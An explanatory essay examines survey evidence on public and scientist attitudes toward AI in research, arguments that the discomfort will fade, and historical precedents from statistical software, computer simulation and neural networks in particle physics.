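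In late September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). For this survey, the polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly drawn panel. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February.

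Neither poll asked about science. But if opinion on medicines hasn't changed much since Pew asked about it in 2025, at least 30% of Americans both want AI to have a role in developing medicines and think AI is developing too quickly. In that case, many people who want AI to slow down are not against its use in science. They may want progress too. In the September poll, about half of adults thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation, and about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

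Political differences also suggest that the two dislikes are separate. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that AI is developing too quickly (76% against 54%). If this came from a dislike of AI-assisted research, Democrats should also be less willing to fund it, but in Wisconsin's survey they were more willing. This may partly be because Democrats generally favour federal spending, though they were also slightly more supportive of industry funding for AI research (57% against 53%).

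The British survey found a similar contrast. People with high "science capital", Ipsos' term for how connected people are to science in their daily lives, tended to stress the benefits of new technologies. But 49% of them thought science and technology develop too fast for the government to control properly, compared with 35% of those with low science capital. The share among all respondents was 42% and has barely changed since Ipsos' series began in 2000, so some of the unease about speed is much older than ChatGPT.

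In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic put mostly the same questions to 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of the company's employees, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. But *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the employees expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The employees know more about models still in development, but they also chose to work for an AI company, so they probably expected a lot from AI before they joined.

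People can expect AI to make a great discovery and still be uncomfortable with the idea, or doubt it will happen and still hope for it. The gap in expectations could still affect attitudes, because a person who doesn't believe that a major discovery is coming has less reason to put up with AI's risks.

People who think AI is good at a task may still not want it involved. Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and 75% rated AI as good as or better than people at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in research in their own job. "Research" here meant a task at work, which for most people is closer to looking things up than to laboratory science. Across all the tasks in the survey, people were more willing to involve AI where they thought it was more capable, so better AI might win over some of those who refused, but not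 those who already think it is capable and still don't want it.

### Why support ranges from 74% to 42%

Two-thirds of Americans see some role for AI in developing drugs, but fewer than half of the British public support funding research that involves generative AI. One project could fall under both questions, for example if a laboratory used a specialised model to find a drug candidate and a chatbot to help analyse the trial. The table lists the main questions in order of support.

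| What the question asked about | Survey | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AI having a role in weather forecasting | Kennedy and colleagues, US | 74% |
| AI having a role in developing medicines | Kennedy and colleagues, US | 66% |
| Research that involves AI | Eom and colleagues, US | 61% |
| Industry funding for research that involves AI | Eom and colleagues, US | 52% |
| Federal funding for research that involves AI | Eom and colleagues, US | 46.5% |
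| Public funding for research that involves generative AI | *Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research*, UK | 42% |

Part of the range comes from whether the question is about government spending. The Wisconsin researchers asked the same people about AI research, industry funding for it and federal funding for it, and support was about 15 points lower for federal funding. Unlike a question about AI's role, a question about spending also brings in people's opinions about taxes and politicians. But this can't explain the fall from 77% to 42% in Britain, because both of those questions were about public funding.

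Alternatively, people may approve of AI when a question names a benefit they care about. The phrase "developing new medicines" may remind them of a reason to use AI in a way that "research" doesn't. Anthropic's survey gives this some support. When Americans chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, 48% included curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's, while 23% included technological progress.

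Few people mention such benefits without prompting. Pew asked the 25% of respondents who rated AI's benefits as high to explain why in their own words. Of these, 23%, or about 6% of all adults, mentioned that AI could expand human and technological abilities, for instance by speeding up scientific and medical progress.

This evidence is indirect because people can hope for a cure without approving of how scientists look for it. In a direct test, researchers would ask a random half of a sample whether public money should pay for research that uses generative AI, and ask the other half the same question about Alzheimer's research that uses generative AI. If the second group were as supportive as Pew's respondents, the lack of a stated benefit would explain much of the British result.

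People's views may also depend on the kind of AI. Scientists often use specialised models to forecast the weather and develop medicines. But the British researchers asked about generative AI, which many people know from chatbots that make things up. In Wisconsin's survey, 53% said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, and only 26% thought generative AI can tell true from false.

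However, the Wisconsin respondents saw generative AI as less risky for society than AI in general, with 40% rating it very or extremely risky, compared with 49% for AI in general. They also saw less benefit in it, as 34% expected little or no benefit to society from generative AI and 25% from AI in general. If the word "generative" does put people off, it may be because they see less point in the technology, not because they fear it more. This is only a partial test, since the questions were about society and not research, and Pew's respondents may have been thinking of either kind of AI.

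People may also be happy for AI to analyse data but not to write. Experiments have tested this more directly than the other explanations, though mostly outside science. Akpinar and colleagues review several of them. In one, participants preferred AI-written answers when they didn't know the source, but the preference weakened once they found out. In another, labelling a text as written with AI didn't change how much readers trusted its quality, but they thought the writer was less qualified and had made less effort.

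Something similar happens with summaries of scientific papers. According to PsyPost, a researcher named Markowitz found that people rated a summary's writer as more trustworthy and credible, though slightly less intelligent, when the summary was AI-generated than when a person had written it. They often mistook the AI's simpler summaries for human work and thought the more complicated human ones came from AI. So people think less of a writer who they know has used AI, but they don't necessarily dislike what AI writes about science.

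Authorship can't be the whole explanation either. Niszczota and Conway asked people about scientists who delegated parts of the research process, and people still objected much more to delegating to an LLM than to a PhD student. The scientists in that experiment were not using AI to forecast the weather or cure a disease, so the experiment doesn't show whether a benefit that people cared about would have changed their minds.

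## Why do some people expect the discomfort to fade?

In August and September 2024, Wiley asked 4,946 researchers in more than 70 countries about 43 uses of AI. For 34 of them, more than half of the respondents expected AI to become mainstream within two years, according to CGTN's *Researchers increasingly embrace AI for scientific research*. Nature's report on the survey, quoted in Price's *How Are Researchers Using AI?* (2025), described AI as likely to become "widely accepted" for preparing manuscripts, writing grant applications and peer review.

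A practice can become "mainstream" without being widely accepted. A researcher who dreads AI peer review could predict its spread as confidently as one who looks forward to it. The Decoder reported that 54% of respondents in the same survey named ethics as a major concern.

Many respondents wanted to use AI more themselves. Academica's *Researchers expect AI use to become mainstream* reports that 72% wanted to use it within two years to prepare manuscripts and 67% to handle large sets of information. But 63% said a lack of clear guidelines or training held them back. Jay Flynn, who runs Wiley's research business, concluded in *Wiley Study Identifies Emerging AI Research Applications* (2025) that researchers were "eager to embrace AI's benefits". If he is right, publishers could remove much of the discomfort by writing clear rules, as Wiley was about to do.

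In an August 2025 Wiley survey of 2,430 researchers, 83% expected AI to become widespread in their field within two years, according to the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As.

People who expect the discomfort to fade give six main reasons. They think people will get used to AI, the tools will improve, and younger researchers will replace older ones. They also think that competition will force reluctant scientists to use AI and so change their opinions of it, that benefits such as new drugs will win people over, and that people will stop noticing tools that work.

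### How new tools spread

Several of these reasons draw on a theory that Everett Rogers popularised in his book *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). A few people try a new tool early. Adoption speeds up as others see them using it, then slows because few non-users are left. On a graph, the share of users follows an S-shaped curve, which forecasters often describe with the logistic formula:

share using the tool at time t = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

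K is the highest share that will ever use the tool, r is the speed of adoption, m is the date when adoption reaches half of K, and e is about 2.718.

For example, Wiley's surveys found that 45% of researchers used AI in their research in spring 2024 and 62% did in August 2025. Suppose everyone eventually uses it, so K is 100%. The ratio of users to non-users doubled in about 16 months, from 0.82 (45/55) to 1.63 (62/38). On a logistic curve it keeps doubling at that pace, which puts r at about 0.52 a year and m at about September 2024. The table compares this forecast with one in which a quarter of researchers never use AI.

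| Date | If everyone eventually uses AI | If use stops at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 (survey) | 45% | 45% |
| August 2025 (survey) | 62% | 62% |
| December 2026 (forecast) | 76% | 70% |
| Spring 2028 (forecast) | 87% | 73% |

Both curves fit the two surveys perfectly, so the surveys can't show where adoption will stop. Different volunteers also answered each survey, which could account for some of the rise.

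More importantly, a diffusion curve shows how many people use a tool, not how many approve of it. If every chemist adopted AI for fear of losing grants, the curve could look the same as if they all loved it. In the Nature poll, two-thirds of the scientists used AI at least monthly, and nearly half of all respondents felt negative about it.

In the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989, people decide whether to use a system by judging how much it would improve their performance at work (its usefulness) and how little effort it would take (its ease of use). In the model, these judgements shape their attitude to the system, which shapes their intention to use it and then their use.

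In Davis's model, attitude means a person's view of using the tool in her own job. A biologist may find a chatbot useful and easy to use, and so use it every day, while believing that its developers stole the books they trained it on. The model helps explain why she uses the chatbot, but it was not designed to predict whether she will stop minding the theft.

### Getting used to AI, or getting better AI

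The familiarity argument is that discomfort comes from novelty and falls with exposure. Wiley's 2025 survey gives it some support. Among corporate researchers, 58% had AI tools from their employer, compared with 40% of all respondents. Corporate researchers also thought AI outperformed humans in half of the uses Wiley listed, compared with 30% for respondents on average. Wiley suggested in *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* that access and support help researchers "move beyond cautious experimentation".

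Companies may also hire people who already like AI, or give them work that suits AI. And the question was about AI's abilities, not about comfort.

Familiarity can also reveal faults. Flynn said that greater use had lowered researchers' expectations of AI, a change he called "a profound maturation". A chemist who discovers that her chatbot invents references may become calmer because she knows what to check, but she may also worry more because she now doubts the papers of colleagues who don't check.

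Another argument is that AI will make fewer mistakes, so complaints about its mistakes will no longer apply. Alison Noble, a biomedical engineer at Oxford who chaired the Royal Society's working group on AI in science, thinks this could happen quickly in some work. She writes in *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI* (2026) that people still have a role in checking AI's literature reviews, but perhaps not for long.

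Noble also explains how complaints could stop too early. Because nobody can see how an AI model reached its conclusion, researchers may accept a wrong one more easily, particularly if it matches their hypothesis. A laboratory that has stopped checking finds fewer errors to complain about, even if the AI makes as many as before. Better accuracy would also not address objections about jobs, copyright or the pleasure of the work.

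### Waiting for the next generation

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and younger people grow up used to it, rather than because the opponents are persuaded. People often shorten this to "science advances one funeral at a time". If the same is true of AI, the discomfort will fade without anyone being persuaded.

Researchers have tested Planck's remark on several scientific revolutions and found little support for it. David Hull and two colleagues (1978) studied how British scientists received Darwin's theory of evolution, published in 1859. Those who still rejected it after 1869 were almost ten years older, on average, than those who had accepted it. But among scientists who accepted it by 1869, age had no relation to how quickly they did so. Sharon Levin, Paula Stephan and Mary Walker revisited the question in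 1995. Fischer reports in *Max Planck on innovation and age* that the written opinions of 78 scientists showed no influence of age.

Older scientists sometimes change their minds first. Peter Messeri (1988) examined the publications of 96 North American earth scientists to find out when each accepted that the continents move. Those who accepted it by 1963, when most of their colleagues still thought the idea absurd, had been working 19 years longer on average than the rest. Younger scientists caught up only after strong evidence arrived in 1966 and 1967. Messeri argued that backing an unpopular idea can damage a career, and that established scientists are less vulnerable to that damage.

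The same may be true of AI. A professor with a permanent job takes less risk than a postdoctoral researcher in admitting that an AI agent ran her analysis. If so, surveys taken while AI is controversial may understate how willing younger scientists will be to defend it later.

The best-known modern study of Planck's remark is *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015). It compared the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar areas whose stars had lived. After a death, the star's collaborators published far fewer papers in the area. Other scientists published 8.6% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these scientists came from other fields and had apparently stayed away because they didn't want to challenge the star, not because the star had blocked their funding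 or papers.

This supports part of Planck's remark, since fields did move in new directions after a death. But the study measured who entered a field, not whether anyone's opinion changed. Azoulay and colleagues write that there has been "little empirical support" for the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. They also caution against applying their results to fields organised differently from the life sciences, such as pure mathematics.

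*Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, an analysis of nearly all biomedical papers since 1946, found that younger researchers' papers were more likely to build on new ideas. Papers with a young first author and an experienced last author were the most likely to, so older researchers were helping.

The argument also fits AI poorly because young people are not clearly more comfortable with it. In the surveys of PhD students and of the public, they were often warier than older people. If that pattern holds, replacing older people with younger ones would increase discomfort.

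Cohort replacement is also slow. If scientific careers last 40 years, about one scientist in 40 retires each year. Even if newcomers were 20 percentage points less likely than retiring scientists to be uncomfortable, the share of scientists who are uncomfortable would fall by only five points in a decade.

### Competition, and opinions that follow

Both supporters and critics of AI often treat its spread as certain. In 2024, Ithaka S+R's *Adoption of Generative AI by Academic Biomedical Researchers* found that both groups typically agreed that adoption "seems inevitable", and in 2026 Noble called rapid adoption "all but inevitable". Scientists who compete for grants and jobs can't easily ignore a tool that lets their rivals publish more.

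Those who expect the discomfort to fade also have to assume that people come to approve of what they do. They might, because someone who does what she believes is wrong feels a conflict, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance, and she can reduce it by deciding that the act is fine.

An experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith (1959) shows when this is likely to happen. They gave students a very dull task, then paid each of them either $1 or $20 to tell someone else that it was interesting. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough excuse for lying, so the students who got it had no need to persuade themselves that the task was interesting.

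A scientist who uses AI because she would otherwise lose her grant can go on disliking it without feeling inconsistent, because the grant explains why she uses it. So stronger pressure to use AI may do less to make scientists approve of it. The Nature poll fits this, but a single poll can't show whether the respondents will come to approve of AI later.

### Benefits that people can see

Some people expect the discomfort to fade as AI produces results. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind calls AI the newest instrument of science and points to breakthroughs in biology, materials science and mathematics (Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*). The most famous example is AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts protein structures. Scientific American's *Don’t Panic. AI Isn’t Coming to End Scientific Exploration* reports that biologists had confirmed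 the structures of about 150,000 of the 200 million proteins in genetic databases by 2018, and that AlphaFold's second version predicted the rest.

A cancer drug that everybody knew AI had found would probably make some sceptics more favourable towards using AI in science. Anthropic's polling found that many Americans hope for this kind of benefit.

AI's success can also cause alarm. In October 2024, the Nobel Prize in Physics went to pioneers of machine learning, and half of the chemistry prize went to two of AlphaFold's developers. Noble sees the prizes as a sign that AI tools have come of age. But according to Scientific American, some people objected that the physics prize wasn't for physics, and one declared physics "officially finished". AI's most spectacular results of 2026 have been in mathematics, and many young researchers in the field have become discouraged.

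Drugs take years to reach patients, who rarely learn how chemists found them. Even a cure might not persuade the people in the Wisconsin survey who thought creating AI was wrong whatever the benefits.

### Tools that people stop noticing

An opinion article in Scientific American compares AI with earlier inventions that won Nobel Prizes, many of which "have since disappeared into their uses". People rarely think about transistors, which won the physics prize in 1956, when they use devices containing billions of them. Neural networks that translate languages or recommend songs are already just part of the service, and the article predicts that AI tools in science will fade into the background in the same way.

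Some specialised models may never have attracted public attention. Cosmos Institute's *Science Needs Scientists* gives the example of machine-learned interatomic potentials, which greatly speed up simulations in chemistry and materials science. Hardly anyone outside research has heard of them, so there is no public discomfort about them to fade.

Most journals now ask authors to declare their use of AI, which reminds authors and readers that it is there, so they take longer to get used to it. If more publishers follow the ACM and stop requiring authors to disclose AI-assisted writing, people may stop noticing it much sooner.

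But people can stop noticing AI without accepting it, and they're less likely to credit it for its benefits if they don't notice it. If patients forget that AI helped find their medicine, for example, the medicine gives them no reason to think better of AI.

### Is AI like earlier tools?

Critics and enthusiasts both point to differences between AI and earlier tools such as transistors and telescopes, which don't propose hypotheses or interpret images. Kohli says that AI is "not merely" a computational engine. Douglas Robertson's 2003 book uses "phase change" to mean a radical change that a new instrument makes possible. Cosmos Institute borrows the term and thinks AI may qualify, partly because it is so accessible. A chemist can use a chatbot or a database of protein structures without having the skills of the people who built them.

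Noble says AI may assist with doing science, but thinking must remain a human responsibility. She cites a study by Michael Gerlich in which frequent users of AI tools tended to score worse on critical thinking. This is a correlation, so weaker critical thinkers may use AI more. If most scientists share Noble's view, discomfort could fade for chores such as reformatting data but persist for choosing hypotheses and interpreting results.

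Some people reply that AI can't take over the part of science that matters most. Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress* argues that AI can't replace human scientists. According to Scientific American, this is because AI depends on data from the physical world and because human experimenters ask questions AI can't. Logic alone won't reveal what dark matter is, for example, because someone has to build and repair a detector.

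The point about data still holds for dark matter. The point about questions is weaker now that the Chalmers laboratory's system chooses its own questions about yeast. Neither point reassures mathematicians, because proofs don't require data from detectors and AI can already solve major problems in their field. The comparison with transistors is therefore weakest in mathematics, while a biologist who uses a model to sort microscope images has more reason to think of it as another instrument.

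### Evidence that could prove each argument wrong

The table gives a prediction for each argument, along with a result that would count against it.

| Argument | If it is right | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| People get used to AI | The same people report more comfort after a year or two of regular use | Regular users stay as uneasy as they were, or become more so |
| The tools improve | Worry about errors falls as AI makes fewer of them, and discomfort falls too | Worry about errors doesn't fall, or people remain uncomfortable for other reasons |
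| Younger researchers replace older ones | Each new group of researchers is more comfortable than the one before, and stays so as it ages | Newcomers are as uneasy as the people they replace |
| Competition changes opinions | Reluctant users come to approve of AI within a few years | Use keeps rising while approval stays flat |
| Benefits win people over | Support rises after a famous success, mostly among people who know that AI contributed | Support stays flat or falls after famous successes |
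| People stop noticing AI | Telling people that AI did a task makes less and less difference to how they rate it | The label makes as much difference once AI is everywhere |

Average comfort could rise because people get used to AI or because the tools improve. Surveyors could separate these explanations by comparing new and long-standing users of the same model. If familiarity matters, the long-standing users should be more at ease, though the comparison only works if they weren't keener on AI to begin with. If better tools matter, both groups should become more comfortable when a better model comes out.

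Average comfort could also rise because unhappy people leave. Suppose 45 of the 100 researchers in a field are uncomfortable with AI, and 15 of those 45 quit. The uncomfortable share falls from 45% to about 35%, although nobody has changed their mind. This is a real possibility in mathematics, where most of the early-career researchers in the MIT students' survey said they had become less likely to stay. Surveyors can detect this effect only by continuing to question people who leave science.

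## How did scientists come to accept computers and statistical software?

When scientists began using statistical software in the 1960s, statisticians found that the programs sometimes gave wrong answers and feared that people would run analyses they did not understand. Programmers have largely fixed these errors. People still misuse the software, but scientists have come to rely on it anyway.

### From desk calculators to SPSS

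Before computers, scientists analysed data with pencil, paper and a desk calculator. One common method was multiple regression, which estimates how several factors relate to an outcome. It gives each factor a weight, called a coefficient, chosen so that the weighted sum of the factors comes as close as possible to the observed outcomes. With six factors and 16 observations, a scientist had to do 448 multiplications before solving the equations for the coefficients.

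Early computers took over the arithmetic, but researchers had to learn the programming language Fortran and write their own programs, according to *SPSS as an ‘inscription device’*, Uprichard, Burrows and Byrne's history of statistical software in British sociology. Packages of ready-made programs removed much of that work. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles, released BMD for medical researchers in 1961. Statisticians at North Carolina State University began writing SAS for agricultural data in 1966, and three researchers at Stanford University developed SPSS for social scientists in 1968.

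The table shows how SPSS spread. The figures up to 1975 come from *SPSS* (Stauber, 2018), an anniversary article by IBM, which now owns the package. The rest come from the company's website, as quoted by Uprichard and colleagues.

| Date | Spread of SPSS |
|---|---|
| End of the 1960s | More than 60 universities |
| 1975 | Nearly 600 organisations, including NASA |
| 1996 | Income of about $84 million |
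| 1997 | Income of $110 million |
| 2002 | Income of $209 million |

The early figures fit the start of an S-shaped diffusion curve, but they are counts of organisations that had SPSS, not of people who approved of it. The later figures are weak evidence about scientists, because the company was buying other software firms and selling more to businesses.

Using SPSS took patience at first. In 1974, Sara Arber began teaching sociology students at the University of Surrey to use it. They punched their instructions into cards, a computer in London ran the job overnight, and the printout that arrived the next day might contain only an error message. A co-author of the SPSS history had several failed runs before he realised that he had used exclamation marks instead of the number one. But in a comment on Stauber's article, a user who started in 1976 recalled that SPSS was "screaming fast" compared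 with a hand calculator.

People also learned to trust computers by checking them. MIT School of Science's *A small particle spurs a computational leap in physics* describes how human and electronic computers checked each other's work for years. Before orbiting the Earth in 1962, the astronaut John Glenn asked for a person to check the machine's figures by hand.

### One problem, many answers

In 1967, James Longley of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics gave several regression programs the same problem. They had to estimate how total US employment from 1947 to 1962 related to six factors, including prices, national output and unemployment. The programs returned very different coefficients, some without a single correct digit.

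The cause was rounding. A computer keeps only a fixed number of digits, and regression programs often subtracted one large number from another nearly equal to it. To measure how much the year varied, for example, a program might add up the squares of the 16 years and subtract 16 times the square of the average year. The first total is 61,121,464 and the second is 61,121,124, so the correct difference is 340. A computer that kept only six digits would round the two totals to 61,121,500 and 61,121,100 and get 400, which is 18% too high.

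Longley's data made the problem much worse, because prices, output and population all rose almost in step with the year. To find the coefficient for the year, a program has to isolate the part of its variation that the other factors can't account for. That part is only about 0.45 out of 340. A rounding error of 60 is far larger, so the coefficient was meaningless, and the printout included no warning.

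Programmers dealt with this by carrying more digits and by using methods that avoid squaring the raw data. Users could also help by subtracting each factor's average from its values first. The 16 years then become numbers from −7.5 to 7.5, whose squares add up to exactly 340, with no large numbers to round.

Accurate arithmetic did not guarantee a useful answer. *The Acceptability of Regression Solutions* (Beaton, Rubin and Barone, 1972) argued that the numerically accurate solution to Longley's problem was "likely to be an unreasonable estimate" of the coefficients, because inaccurate data or an unsuitable model can affect the result more than the method of computing it. When six factors rise together for 16 years, the data contain very little information about which of them matters, and no program can add more.

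### How programmers fixed the errors

The arithmetic in statistical software took decades to correct. At a forum held by the US National Research Council in 1991, the statistician William Eddy said that about 300 packages on the market did not meet his minimum standards. Eddy (1991), in *Closing Remarks*, also guessed that companies had written 400 separate programs for the same regression calculation, which he called "simply stupid". Paul Velleman of Cornell University trusted the market more, and thought that weak packages tended to survive only in niches. But Velleman (1991), in *Serendipitous Data and Future Statistical Software*, pointed out that users often didn't report errors because they assumed that "computers don't make mistakes" and that any problem was their own fault.

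Benchmarks made errors easier to find. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, responded to industry's concerns about accuracy by publishing datasets with certified answers. It offers 58 of them, and programmers can run their software on each and compare the results. One file, *Longley.dat*, contains Longley's 16 years of data, which NIST rates at the highest level of difficulty. A 2026 release of the free package gretl still included the file.

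*Assessing the Reliability of Statistical Software* (McCullough, 1999) still found weaknesses in SAS, SPSS and S-Plus 32 years after Longley's paper. All three had flawed random number generators, and SAS and SPSS had problems with some analyses of variance, a standard way of comparing groups. That same year, the US Geological Survey described the most dangerous case as a package whose results look reasonable but are grossly incorrect. Companies such as SAS and Stata now publish how their software performs on NIST's datasets.

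NIST's *Linear Regression* cautions that a package may pass every test and still fail on a user's own data. But the tests cover standard calculations that thousands of scientists use, so an ordinary user now has little reason to worry about the arithmetic.

### Analyses that users did not understand

Many people at the 1991 forum were more worried about users than about programs. According to the National Research Council's *Morning Discussion* (1991), Mike Guilfoyle, who helped people at the University of Pennsylvania with their data, said that people who mastered a package tended to assume they also understood the statistics. He said the software made things so easy that "people can sit there and fake it". Paul Tukey of the research company Bellcore replied that people could fake it with the old packages too.

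Others gave examples. Raymond Jason of National Public Radio, who had no statistics degree, had designed and analysed experiments with software anyone could buy by mail order. He said he had come very close to a major disaster, and that other experts, not the manual, had helped him avoid it. Richard Jones of the Philip Morris Research Center had caught a chemist, whose instrument analysed the data automatically, using an unnecessarily complicated equation because it gave a correlation of 0.998, when a simpler analysis gave 0.994. An equation with more adjustable numbers will usually fit the data more closely, even if it only matches random noise better, so the extra 0.004 was a poor reason to choose it.

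The speakers disagreed about what to do. Tukey hoped for software that would warn users about grossly inappropriate analyses. Barbara Ryan thought the problem was education, though she noted that some people first learned statistics from a software manual. When Paul Games of Pennsylvania State University complained about users who drew causal conclusions from correlations, Forrest Young replied that the major packages had recently added analyses of that kind.

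Daryl Pregibon had already tried to build the kind of software Tukey wanted. In the 1980s he and a colleague at Bell Labs wrote REX, an expert system, which is a program that applies rules taken from human experts. *Artificial Intelligence and Statistics* (1986) explains that REX was for "statistically naive" users, who could not use existing software safely because they did not know how real data differ from textbook examples.

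*(Back to) The Future of Statistical Software #futureofstats* (Peng, 2013) quotes Pregibon's account to the forum of how people reacted to REX. Statisticians who watched it at work disliked it because they would have done the analysis differently and wanted more control, while non-statisticians loved it and wanted less control. Pregibon said the non-statisticians didn't really want the system, and that "they wanted answers". REX never caught on, partly because it couldn't take account of what the data were about.

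In the National Research Council's *Afternoon Discussion* (1991), Keith Muller, another speaker, said that people who consult a statistician are often asking the wrong question of their data. He thought this was the deepest problem and that software might never solve it. Pregibon agreed, and said working out the real problem was the most interesting and difficult part of an analysis.

Uprichard and colleagues argue that once SPSS ran on personal computers, in the mid-1980s, sociology teachers spent less time on how researchers construct and interpret numbers, and more on which buttons to click and which parts of the output to read. Menus also influenced which methods people used. The histogram was in SPSS's main graph menu, but the stem-and-leaf plot, a chart that also shows the individual values, was hidden under the options for another command. Their history relies on textbooks, colleagues'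 memories and their own experience, so it shows that teaching changed but not that sociologists' analyses got worse.

### Acceptance without an answer

Later disputes over p-values suggest that the statisticians were right to worry about misuse. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Many fields call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. Suppose a psychologist tests 20 unrelated ideas, all of them wrong. Her chance of getting at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Those tests could take days on a desk calculator, but SPSS can run them in seconds. If she publishes only one significant result, readers won't know about the other 19 tests.

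In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration reported repeating 100 published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. The next year, the American Statistical Association warned scientists not to base conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Speakers at the 1991 forum had already made similar complaints, including that in a very large dataset "everything in sight becomes statistically significant".

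Software is only partly to blame for unreliable findings. Journals prefer positive results, many studies are too small, and scientists misused statistics before they had computers. Carelessness also contributes. *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021), from It Will Never Work in Theory, cites 2011 research finding that scientists who were less willing to share their data made more errors in their analyses. But cheap computing made it much easier to try one analysis after another until one gave the desired result.

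None of this made scientists give up their packages. The Small Pond Science blog post *Open source software doesn’t necessarily mean we’ll have better stats* (2016) accepts that SPSS is a black box, but calls it "a mighty robust black box". Its author knew of no errors in the results of widely used packages, although McCullough had published a list of weaknesses in 1999. This trust depended on the software's reputation and long use, not on inspection.

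The statisticians' objection faded from everyday research without being answered. A biologist could get a reliable regression in seconds, and bad analyses mostly hurt other people, years later. New students learned statistics with the software and had no earlier practice to compare it with. Scientists later returned to the problem of misuse, but they treated it as a fault in how people do statistics, not as a reason to stop using computers.

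### A simulation with an unexpected result

Computer simulation raised a different question, because it produced results that nobody could have worked out by hand. In the early 1950s the physicists Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam used the MANIAC computer at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, to study a vibrating chain. Mary Tsingou wrote the program, which represented the chain as a row of 32 or 64 weights joined by springs. In an ideal spring, the force is proportional to the stretch, but the team added a small term that made the force not quite proportional.

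They started the chain vibrating in one simple wave. Physicists expected the extra term to mix the energy gradually among all the possible waves until each had a similar share, much as heat spreads through a metal bar. In the computer simulation, the energy moved into a few other waves and then returned almost entirely to the original one.

The result appeared in a Los Alamos report in 1955, after Fermi's death. It became influential because other scientists could repeat the calculation and eventually found an explanation. In 1965, Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal used further simulations to trace the behaviour to solitons, waves that pass through one another and keep their shape.

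A sceptic could also test the simulation by dividing time into smaller steps to see whether the result changed, or by checking that the total energy stayed constant, as it should. Such tests don't show that the equations describe a real material, so scientists who trust simulations still compare them with observations. Mathematicians took longer to accept computers' help with proofs.

### Neural networks in particle physics

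Particle physics is a closer precedent for AI, because the neural networks it uses are a form of AI. They learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by people. Physicists smash particles together and search the debris for rare events. They traditionally picked these out by setting limits, called cuts. For example, they might keep only collisions in which a particle's energy exceeded a certain value. A neural network instead combines many measurements into one score for how closely a collision resembles the event they are looking for.

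Physicists began using neural networks in the late 1980s, according to the HEP Software Foundation's *History of HEP and ML*. *The Use of Neural Networks in High Energy Physics* (Denby, 1992) reports that their results were generally of high quality and sometimes better than those of traditional methods. The networks also suited detectors that had to recognise patterns within a few millionths of a second.

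Some physicists were uneasy about neural networks. *A Comparison of the Use of Binary Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Bowser-Chao and Dzialo, 1992) compared them with decision trees, which sort collisions with a series of yes-or-no questions. Decision trees performed about as well in simulations of the search for the top quark, then an undiscovered particle. Bowser-Chao and Dzialo also argued that decision trees avoided "reservations about the 'black box' nature" of neural networks. A physicist can rewrite a decision tree as ordinary cuts and estimate its errors by the usual methods.

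Acceptance came slowly. In 1999, *Neural Networks for Analysis of Top Quark Production* reported that neural networks were a significant improvement over conventional methods and predicted a prominent place for them. In 2001, DØ, one of the detector teams at Fermilab near Chicago, made the first particle search that used neural networks to separate the wanted events from the background, according to *Observation of Single Top Quark Production at the Tevatron Collider* (2010).

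Between about 2000 and 2015, many physicists preferred boosted decision trees to neural networks. The HEP Software Foundation attributes this to the weaker performance of the neural networks of the 1990s. Physicists returned to neural networks around 2015, when much better ones arrived, even though these had more layers and were harder to interpret.

Testing probably did more than explanation to win physicists over. They could train a network on simulated collisions, where they knew the right answer, and then test it on others not used in training. The team that observed single top quarks ran such a test after every round of training. Physicists also compared networks' results with those of traditional algorithms, as the MIT article describes.

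Machine learning is now standard in particle physics. CERN Courier places it at the forefront of analysis in the field, and US Particle Physics' *Particle Physicists Advance Artificial Intelligence* says physicists have used AI for decades. In AIhub's *#AAAI2026 invited talk* (2026), the physicist Daniel Whiteson describes using machine learning on collisions at the Large Hadron Collider.

But physicists still want more than correct scores. Vincenzo Innocente, who pioneered AI at the CERN laboratory, told Scientific American that he was "not satisfied with just distinguishing cats from dogs", because a scientist wants to say what the difference is. Physicists can use the networks without that explanation because a network usually does one step of the work, and people still decide what to look for, estimate the errors and argue about what the result means.

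### How far AI resembles statistical software

The table compares statistical packages with both kinds of AI.

| | Statistical package | Specialised model | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the same input give the same output? | Yes, unless the method uses random numbers | Usually | Often not |
| Can people trace errors? | Yes, if they can read the code | They can rarely explain one error, but can measure how often errors occur | Only in parts, such as code that it writes |
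| Does the user choose the method? | Yes, though defaults influence the choice | The user chooses the task, and the developers have fixed the method | Only if the user specifies it |

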